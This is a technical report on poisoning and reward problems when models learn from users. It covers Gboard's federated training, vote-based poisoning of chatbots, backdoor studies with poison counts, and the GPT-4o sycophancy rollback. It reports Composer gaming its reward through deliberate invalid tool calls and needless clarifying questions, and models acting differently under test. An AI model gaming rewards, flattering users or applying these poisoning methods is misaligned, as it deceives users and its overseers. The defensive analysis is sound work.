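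An attacker who types hostile text into an ordinary copy of Gboard is subject to both limits, but one who modifies the software could send an update of any length and take part again too soon. To prevent this, Google asks each phone for an attestation token as evidence that it is running genuine software. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) says the token is meant to keep out botnets, which are networks of hijacked or automated devices. The token contains no device identifier, and the training service discards it before combining the updates. This protects users' privacy, but it also means the service has no lasting record that would show a phone taking part too often.

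For some models, including one for US English, Google adds secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. The server then can't measure an individual update or clip one that is too long. Sun and colleagues mention a possible remedy, a range proof, which a phone would use to prove that its hidden update is within the cap. In 2019 researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this.

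Google also can't screen the text. It tests each finished model on live users before release, but the tests measure things like typing speed and how often people accept a suggestion. A planted response to one rare phrase would hardly change those averages.

### What differential privacy proves about poisoning

Google adds the noise for privacy, so that nobody can work out from the finished model what one person typed. This guarantee is called differential privacy. In its simplest form, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, so a smaller ε makes the guarantee stricter. Google applies the guarantee to each phone's data rather than each person's.

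"Any outcome" includes the finished model suggesting an insult after a certain politician's name. A magnitude cap alone limits only how much the weights change, but combining it with noise also limits the probability of that behaviour. The guarantee holds even for phrases that no honest user types, unlike the anomaly detector's ceiling, which depended on honest data.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on poisoning. Suppose *k* attackers join one at a time. Each can multiply the probability of the outcome by at most *e*^ε, so together they can multiply it by at most *e*^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.1, ten attackers can raise it by a factor of about 2.7 and a hundred by a factor of about 22,000. To raise the probability by a factor τ, an attacker therefore needs at least

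$$k \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\varepsilon}$$

phones. Raising a chance of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 means multiplying it by 5,000, which takes at least 86 phones when ε = 0.1.

Gboard's values of ε are much higher. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports values between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than 30 models. At 13.69, the guarantee allows a single phone's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 880,000, so it rules out almost nothing.

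That figure makes the guarantee look weaker than it is, because ε has to cover extremely unlikely outcomes. Google also publishes a second number, ρ, from a version of differential privacy that suits its bell-shaped noise better. By the standard rules for ρ, *k* phones can raise the probability of an outcome from *p* to at most

$$\exp\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/p)} - k\sqrt{\rho}\right)^2\right),$$

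as long as the inner bracket is positive. The model with ε = 13.69 has ρ = 1.86, so one phone could raise a chance of 1 in 10,000 to at most about 6 per cent.

The last column of this table uses the bound from ρ where Google has published it, and otherwise the bound from ε.

| Model | Rounds | Most times one phone took part | ε | Fewest phones that could turn 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
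| Portuguese, Portugal (2023) | 530 | 8 | 13.69 | 2 |
| Spanish, Spain (2023) | 1,900 | 3 | 5.37 | 4 |
| English, US, with secure aggregation (2023) | 1,360 | 2 | 4.49 | 5 |
| Portuguese, Brazil (2024) | 2,000 | 2 | 0.994 | 9 |

The Brazilian model did best because Google could draw on a very large population. Each round used more than 12,000 phones, and each phone could take part at most twice in 14 days.

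These numbers are minimums for a perfect attacker, and a real attack might need thousands of phones. Ma and colleagues attacked simple differentially private models and succeeded once they could poison enough of the data, but the models resisted better than the theory predicted. The bounds still show that Gboard's published guarantees offer very little proven protection against an attacker with ten or more phones. The guarantees also cover only one training run, so an attacker who fails can try again when Google trains the next model.

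Google's guarantees include an allowance for failure, δ, of 1 in 10 billion. This is too small to affect the table, but it would matter for outcomes that were almost impossible to begin with. Ma and colleagues show that, in such cases, an attacker with enough data might achieve a target that pure ε-privacy would rule out.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers only phones that faithfully follow the algorithm, including the limits on taking part, as Xu and colleagues state in a footnote. They add that a phone that breaks the rules does not weaken the guarantee for the others. That is enough for privacy, since cheats put only their own secrets at risk, but a defence against poisoning has to limit the cheats themselves. A bound based on this guarantee therefore applies to people who type hostile text into genuine software, but not to somebody who has removed the clipping and still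 passes Google's check.

### Experiments on clipping

Researchers have tested clipping by trying to plant backdoors in models trained by simulated federated learning. A backdoor makes a model respond wrongly to inputs the attacker has chosen, while the model otherwise works normally. Unlike the proofs, these experiments show how well particular attacks work.

Sun and colleagues, three of whom worked at Google, obtained the most encouraging results. They used digits handwritten by 3,383 people and selected 30 of them in each round. An attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. When the length of each update was capped at 3, the attack failed and the model read other digits almost as well as before, because about 90 per cent of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. With a cap of 5, clipping alone didn't stop the attack, but adding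 a little noise weakened it. The attack was also less effective when attackers made up less than 1 per cent of users.

Honest users in this experiment could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, and their updates helped to repair the damage. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, chose targets that honest users were unlikely to have. For example, they tried to make an image model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and a next-word model complete sentences about Athens negatively. The backdoors worked in five tasks when 0.5 to 1 per cent of users were attackers. The next-word test used data from 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 taking part in each round.

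Wang and colleagues then tested five defences on three of the tasks: recognising images, reading digits and judging whether tweets were positive. An attacker took part once every ten rounds. Attackers who could choose their own updates and kept them within the length limit got past all five defences, including clipping. Attackers who could only supply false data also got past clipping. Clipping failed because each clipped update still planted part of the backdoor, and the parts added up.

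Taking part less often slowed the attack but didn't stop it if training went on long enough. This counts against relying on a waiting time alone, although Gboard also limits the number of rounds. The attack was weaker when honest users had some of the same rare examples with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong even when they had half of them.

Stronger noise stopped the backdoor in the image task, but it made the model less accurate, especially on the rare planes. A stricter defence, which accepts only the update most similar to the others, never accepted one from an honest user who had pictures of those planes. People with unusual data, such as keyboard users who write in a minority dialect, may therefore lose the most from such defences.

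Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why clipping has trouble stopping backdoors that rely on rare inputs. They prove that, under certain conditions, if a small change to an input can fool a model, a correspondingly small change to its weights can plant a backdoor. A clipping limit low enough to block every such change might also prevent ordinary learning.

The results for text are mostly discouraging. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports a word-prediction test in which a backdoor survived clipping and noise when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), capping the size of updates at 10 for a model trained on Reddit comments left three backdoors working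 60 to 70 per cent of the time. On a collection of tweets, a cap of 15 left the backdoor working about 43 per cent of the time, and adding a little noise reduced this to about 35 per cent.

None of these experiments used Gboard's settings. Sun and colleagues deliberately added less noise than a privacy guarantee requires, and Gboard averages updates from far more phones in each round. The Gboard models of 2023 had at most about 6.4 million weights. Wang and colleagues found smaller models harder to backdoor in the two tasks where they compared sizes, so Gboard may be less vulnerable than a large chatbot under the same limits.

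Gboard's waiting time increases the number of phones an attacker needs. If 5 per cent of a round is enough, as in the 2018 test, an attacker must fill 325 of Gboard's 6,500 places. Without a waiting time, the same 325 phones could in principle fill those places in every round. In the 2023 model for Portugal, a phone could return only after 54 rounds, so filling 325 places in every round would take at least 17,550 phones. For Brazil, where the gap was 909 rounds, it would take about 295,000. These estimates apply only if the attacker's phones obey the timer.

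### Moving the limits to the server

Google has since built a system that moves most of this work off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already uses it to train Gboard models. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The server can decrypt the data only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from the operator and can prove which program it is running. Google publishes the programs that may use the data, so outsiders can inspect them.

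The whole training loop now runs on the server. An attacker can still upload false text, but can no longer send a specially made update or skip the clipping. The server also decides how often it uses each upload, so changing a phone's timer has no effect. The bound from differential privacy covers each hostile upload as well as the honest ones, provided the protected environment works as intended. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have known security limitations.

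The new system also spreads participation more evenly. When training an English model for 5,000 rounds, it used each upload at most three times, with at least 1,822 rounds between uses. Under the old system, a phone could take part eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. The old server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. An attacker could have exploited this by leaving phones plugged in and connected all day. In a Japanese model trained the old way, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, so the attacker's phones could have made up a larger share of the training than of the population. The new system used all 17.8 million uploads it had collected, with no bias towards particular phones.

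These changes had little effect on users. Google compared an English model from the new system with the existing model, using 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed suggested words stayed about the same, while ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. By the formula given earlier, at least five phones, up from three, would be needed to turn a chance of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 2.

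Daly and colleagues designed the system for privacy and don't report any tests against poisoning. An attacker with many phones, real or simulated, can still make many uploads, so Google depends on checks that each upload comes from a genuine device. Google could in principle also screen users' text for signs of poisoning without any employee reading it, because the system's programs can process each user's data inside the protected environment.

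## Poisoning a language model with votes

Someone who votes on a chatbot's answers has less control over what the model learns from than someone who types on Gboard, where users write the training text themselves. The voter chooses the question and the vote, but the model writes the answer. Developers also had reason to treat votes as low-risk because they expected many honest users to dilute the votes of a few hostile ones, and expected preference tuning, which trains a model to favour answers that people rated well, to change the model's style more than its knowledge.

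*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, MIT, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether an attacker could plant false claims and insecure code using only requests and votes. The votes often made a small model choose a false claim over a true one, but rarely made it state an invented fact in answer to an open question.

### The experiment

The attacker has an ordinary account and sends requests that the model sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes falsely. The attacker votes for the false answers and against the true ones. The operator later trains the model on everybody's votes and releases the new version to all users.

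Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the results on a second model of similar size. The standard training set had 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200, and the other 1,800 came from a public collection that stood in for honest users. The main training method was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. Training adjusted only an adapter, and each run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

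Hillel and colleagues tried to plant three things in the model: an invented animal called a "wag", made-up financial news such as a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index, and a preference for code that turns off the check on a website's security certificate.

The researchers used a program to assemble the attacker's examples and assign the votes, rather than attacking a live service. In a separate test of whether models produce the false answers when asked in this way, GPT-5 did so in 43 per cent of attempts and Zephyr in 68 per cent.

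### Why a vote on one request affects another

A language model uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so a change that makes a false sentence about wags more likely in one conversation can also make it more likely in another. The effect is stronger when the two requests are similar. The model later chose the false claim 65 per cent of the time when the attacker's requests had included the ordinary question that other users might ask, and 51 per cent of the time when they hadn't.

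The attacker also needs a request to which the model gives the desired answer only some of the time. If the model never gives that answer, the attacker cannot vote for it, and if the model always gives it, voting for it has little effect.

### Forced choices and open answers

In most of the tests, the model chose between a true statement and a false one. In the others, it answered an open question, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the planted material.

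| Planted material | Poisoned examples | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Forced choice | 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Forced choice | 81%, up from 34% |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Forced choice | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Forced choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open request | 60% |
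| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | 16% |

The model's general ability hardly changed. After the attack with the invented animal, it scored about 60 per cent on TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many subjects, down from 63 per cent before training. Like BlenderBot's less safe update, the poisoned model would probably have passed an evaluation gate that tested only general ability.

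A model that guessed at random in the forced-choice test would choose the false statement half the time, so the 51 per cent result could mean that the model had become unsure, not that it had accepted the claim. The 65 per cent result is better evidence of a learned preference. But the attacker's requests, like the test, gave the model both competing answers, so the test resembled the training more closely than an ordinary user's question would.

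Open questions were much harder to influence. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. The 16 per cent result came from a preliminary experiment in which half the votes were hostile. Hillel and colleagues expect that enough hostile votes would close the gap, but they haven't shown this. They also used different settings for the open-question tests, with smaller training steps and three passes through the data, to keep the model from collapsing.

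In another experiment, they put the false claims straight into the training data as well-rated answers to ordinary questions, and 200 examples were enough for the model to repeat the claims in 93 per cent of open answers. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model new "facts". The attack seems to have been limited mainly by poor transfer from the attacker's contrived requests to plain questions, so it does help that users can't write the answers they vote on.

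It helped much less with insecure code, which appeared in 60 per cent of open answers after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that getting a model to favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, the most worrying votes are those that reinforce bad behaviour the model can already produce.

With DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the same attack on the invented animal produced 11 per cent in the forced choice and 5 per cent in open answers. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the 11 per cent is the final rate or the increase. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable to KTO's, but it is far smaller on either reading. The weakness therefore isn't confined to one training method, though the choice of method matters a great deal.

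### Why the reference model did not prevent the change

Hillel and colleagues' training, like that of Optimus, penalised the model for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy. In its simplest form, training with such a penalty tries to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here π is the new model, π_ref is the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference, averaged over the new model's answers.

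This soft cap on total drift allows any change if the reward is high enough, whereas a hard cap would forbid any change beyond a certain distance.

Suppose the reference model gives a true and a false answer to some request equally often, and hostile votes are worth +1 for the false answer and −1 for the true one. If the new model always gives the false answer, its average reward on that request rises from 0 to 1. The false answer has become twice as likely, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value Hillel and colleagues used for KTO, the penalty is only 0.07. Even if the reference model had given the false answer 5 per cent of the time, the penalty would be 0.3 and the gain in reward 1.9.

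A stronger penalty would help, but it would also weaken the influence of honest users. β would have to be about 5, or fifty times higher, to keep the false answer in the first example below 60 per cent. An equally unanimous set of honest votes could then also move the model only from 50 to 60 per cent.

KTO and DPO build the comparison with the reference model into their training formulas instead of subtracting a separate penalty, but β plays a similar role. With β = 0.1, the weight DPO gives a pair of answers falls to half its initial value only after training has shifted the odds between them by a factor of about 59,000.

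Even a hard cap on this measure could miss a planted claim, because the divergence is an average over many requests. If one request in a million is about wags, raising the probability of the false answer from 5 per cent to 100 per cent adds only 0.000003 to the average. An operator would need to measure drift on particular subjects and guess which ones an attacker might choose.

The choice of reference model also matters, as it did for Optimus. If the operator replaces the reference with the latest model before each training run, the penalty limits only the change in that run and helps preserve any poison from earlier runs.

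### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the data. In the test with false financial news, the poisoned share fell from 10 per cent (200 of 2,000 examples) to 1 per cent (100 among 10,000 clean ones), but the attack's success rate fell only from 81 to 73 per cent.

They suggest that the hostile votes reinforce one another and that honest votes on other subjects don't cancel them. If so, the language model lacks the protection that honest requests gave the anomaly detector.

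Souly and colleagues had found the same pattern in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text collected mostly from the web. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, so that the models would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

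They also tested fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes these attacks as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. A trigger phrase makes the attacker's task easier than in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, because honest data don't contain the phrase. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poison, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages.

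Research from 2026 has mostly supported the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took a model that runs commands on a computer and trained it to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and it often did with 1,000 or more. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports more than 90 per cent success with just 23 poisoned examples in a small training set. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples were about as effective in a training set of 10,000 as in one of 2,500.

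The share of poisoned examples still affects how well an attack stays hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoored models also leaked credentials without the trigger, which makes them easier to catch. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a case in which clean data weakened the attack itself, but the defender needed enough of it from a trusted source, which an operator that learns from anonymous votes may not have.

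The evidence on model size is less consistent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in pretraining and then put the models through three clean training stages. All the models saw the same amount of text, and 0.1 per cent of it was poison, so each saw the same amount of poison. They counted an attack as successful if the model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate was 13 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 per cent at 1.7 billion and 93 per cent at 4 billion.

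*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for a subtler attack, which makes a model favour one name over another without a trigger. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the poison's effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no clear trend with size among models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

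Collecting more clean data therefore seems to be weak protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples, but operators shouldn't treat 250 as a universal threshold. For votes, the evidence comes mainly from Hillel and colleagues' forced-choice tests, which used at most 10,000 clean examples. The effect of 100 votes could also be smaller on commercial models, which may combine votes with other signals, as OpenAI did for GPT‑4o.

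### Other ways to poison feedback

Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of a model's answers, as Meta did with votes for BlenderBot 3x. This extra stage between the votes and the language model gives some protection. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a hostile worker among the people paid to make such comparisons. The worker added a secret word to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as the better one.

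The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5 per cent of the data, cut its accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75 to 44 per cent when the secret word was present. But the attacker had to poison about 2,100 comparisons, or about 5 per cent, before the chatbot reliably gave harmful answers. In the second stage, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can't choose or label them. This protection was weaker when training made more passes over the data or when the attacker aimed at a single harmful topic.

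Some systems learn from material their users write, which removes the main obstacle Hillel and colleagues' attacker faced. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) studied coding assistants that learn from users' corrections to suggested code. An attacker can use automated accounts to accept a suggestion, rewrite it to include a flaw and let the system collect the result. The researchers tested this on an open-source assistant they had extended to keep learning. A small number of such corrections planted backdoors that led it to suggest vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious software libraries.

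They also attacked an assistant that stores users' corrections and shows the model similar ones as examples. That attack changed no weights, so a cap on weight changes would not have affected it. An attacker can test a system's filters in advance by submitting several kinds of harmless feedback and seeing which kinds affect the next version.

Votes need screening even when nobody is organising an attack. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, analysed users' comments on chatbot answers in two large collections of real conversations. Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. In one collection, many of these requests were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, and users praised the model for complying. An operator that rewarded every praised answer would reward some of this compliance.

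Another language model used to screen feedback might reject honest corrections in the cases where they would be most useful to the model being trained. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment, then looked at cases where only the revision that used the comment had fixed the fault. In answers that they had damaged on purpose, a strong judging model preferred the corrected version in 55 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on which model had made the revision. In real conversations the figure was 34 to 54 per cent, though that result is less certain because human checkers often disagreed about whether the fault had been fixed.

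### What ten votes per account would cost the attacker

Hillel and colleagues' attacker faced no limit on votes, so one account could have supplied all the hostile votes. If the operator used at most ten votes from each account in a training run, the attacker would need one account for every ten hostile votes. The last column of the table shows how many accounts the attacker would need if success depended on the share of hostile votes rather than their number, and the operator had a million honest votes.

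| Result | Hostile votes in the experiment | Accounts if the number matters | Accounts if the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news chosen 73% of the time | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Invented animal chosen 65% of the time, or insecure code in 60% of open answers | 200 | 20 | about 11,100 |
| Invented facts in 16% of open answers | 5,000 | 500 | 100,000 |

The evidence supports the lower figures, at least for forced choices. Having to register ten or twenty accounts would hardly deter anyone where registration requires only an email address. The cap is more effective against the last attack, which needs 500 accounts for a much weaker result.

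A cap on each account's votes has to cover the whole training run, and later runs too if the operator reuses old votes. If the cap is only ten votes a day and the operator trains once a month, a single account can contribute 300 votes, more than the attack on the invented animal needed.

A limit on votes about the same subject might hinder this attacker more, because the attacker's 200 votes all concern one claim while honest users' votes are spread over many subjects. If the operator used at most 20 votes from closely similar requests, opening more accounts wouldn't help unless the attacker also disguised the similarity. The limit would also slow learning about any subject that many honest users ask about at once, such as a major news event. An attacker who votes early could use up the allowance before honest users correct the answer, unless the operator collects all the votes first and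 then picks 20 at random.

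## Evaluation before release: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Cursor's Composer in 2026

Vote caps and intake screening act before training, while an evaluation gate tests the model afterwards. The gate can catch a harmful change whatever its cause, but only if one of the tests covers the behaviour that changed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT that had done well in most of its tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users, a problem that arose without any attacker.

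The updated model was too eager to please, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company saw this as a possible safety problem, and it had realised how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### How users' votes changed the reward

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It was also meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

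Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while signals of user approval score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If user approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has the remaining weight, the honest answer leads by

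0.3(1 − *w*) − 0.5*w* = 0.3 − 0.8*w*.

The honest answer loses its lead when *w* reaches 0.375. If OpenAI separately tests two changes that each raise *w* from 0 to 0.2, the honest answer stays ahead in both tests. Together, the changes raise *w* to 0.4, and training favours flattery.

In an earlier and shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and compared the later one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. But OpenAI gave neither the weights of its signals nor any test scores, so outsiders can't check how much the votes contributed.

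A limit on the combined weight of all the votes might have helped here. A cap on votes per account would have done little, because the fault didn't depend on a few people voting often, and screening out hostile users wouldn't have helped either.

### What the tests covered

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it, including A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

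| Check | What it looked for | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test | Votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The small group of users seemed to like the model |
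| Expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in use | Some said its behaviour felt slightly off |

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI hadn't told its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about changes in tone and style.

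The A/B test gave little independent evidence, because votes were among its measures and the update had trained the model to earn votes. A good result could show that the training had worked, but not that the answers were good for users. For example, a user may vote for an answer because they enjoy its praise of a reckless plan, then regret the plan a month later.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few testers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

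An attacker could exploit the same kind of gap, because hostile votes can teach a model a behaviour while barely changing its benchmark scores. Testers would probably be less likely to notice that behaviour than sycophancy, which can affect ordinary conversations on almost any subject.

### From release to rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model.

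The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a message that chief executive Sam Altman posted on Tuesday, when all free users had the old version again but paying users were still waiting.

Changing the system prompt was faster than changing the weights, and OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm. This fix works only when staff can describe the fault in an instruction. They could tell the model to flatter less, but they would have to discover a planted response to a rare phrase before they could forbid it.

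ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, which means an average of at least 71 million a day. If each of them had one conversation with the faulty model, a problem that occurred in one in 10,000 conversations would have reached about 7,000 people a day.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and sometimes offer new models to volunteers first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates; it had not announced this one because it expected little difference. It would now treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' judgement.

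The sycophancy tests guard against a repeat of that fault. Letting testers' doubts block a release is more useful against faults that nobody has predicted, but testers must spend time with each version. That is feasible with five major updates in a year and much harder with several a day.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer is a coding agent that can read and edit files, run commands and search a codebase for a programmer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trains it on simulated programming tasks. In a March 2026 post, Jackson and colleagues describe a further stage, in which Composer learns from live use. Cursor wanted this stage because programmers are harder to simulate than their computers.

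In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version. Software infers rewards from what users did, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs the regression tests before it releases the updated model.

Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output. He declined to answer when the interviewer asked about the reward signal used in training.

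Live use gives less information per task than simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provides computing infrastructure for Composer, says in the same interview that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at one task and compare them. A real user gives the model one attempt. Failures in live use also waste people's time, so Cursor first trains the model in simulation until it is good enough for people to want to use it.

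Jackson and colleagues report these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before the response | −10.3% |

All three measures improved modestly. Jackson and colleagues don't state how many people took part, the margin of error, or whether the percentages are relative changes. The first two measures also seem close to the signals Composer learns from, so this test may have the same weakness as OpenAI's. The measures don't show whether the edits that stayed were secure or easy to maintain.

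### Two ways in which Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of it in live training, neither involving a hostile user.

The first concerned tool calls, the structured commands that let Composer read files or use the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for making one. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it would probably fail.

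In the update formula given earlier for Tab, leaving an example out has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20 per cent of the time. Attempting the task then earns −0.6 on average, so the model does better by making a broken call, which earns 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If they also earn −1, attempting the task becomes the better choice again. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the fault.

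The case is also a warning about intake screening. If an operator discards every session that looks abusive, the model gets no penalty for what it wrote in them. The operator could instead keep some of these sessions and have trusted reviewers supply the rewards.

In the second case, part of the reward was based on the code that Composer wrote, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

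A test suite might have missed the early part of that decline. Cursor tests whether Composer 2 avoids editing code when the user only asked a question. A model that edits less could score better on that test while getting worse at its main job.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users complain when they can't get their work done. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The argument holds best for faults that annoy people quickly, such as broken tool calls. But the users who tried the new GPT‑4o liked it, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release a worse model.

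Cursor has since found more reward hacking in simulated training. It launched Composer 2.5 on 18 May, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In one training exercise, Cursor removed a feature from a program and asked the model to write it again. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found these cases using AI agents as monitoring tools. The post doesn't discuss learning from live users.

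### What a good test score can hide

CursorBench, the main test suite, consists of tasks from sessions in which Cursor's engineers used coding agents. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two widely used public benchmarks. Cursor also tests how Composer handles ambiguous requests, instructions, interruptions and code quality. This makes the suite a good check on ordinary programming. But Cursor's engineers don't use every language or library that customers use, so a fault that affects only an obscure language or library could go undetected.

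Chance also limits what the tests can detect. Composer 2 solves 61.3 per cent of CursorBench tasks. If Cursor made 1,000 independent attempts with each of two equally good versions, their scores would differ by more than 4.3 percentage points about one time in twenty. A real fall of half a point would be too small to detect, but fourteen such falls in a row would add up to seven points, and on a five-hour cycle that could happen in three days. Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the noise, as does making more attempts. Jackson and colleagues say they test whether a new version is worse than the previous one, but they don't say whether they also compare it with an older, fixed version.

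Test conditions can affect the result too. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and behave differently than it would in real use. Cursor reduced this risk in Composer 2's evaluations during training by running a copy of the production software, so the model had the same tools and instructions as it would with customers.

### Which limits Cursor describes

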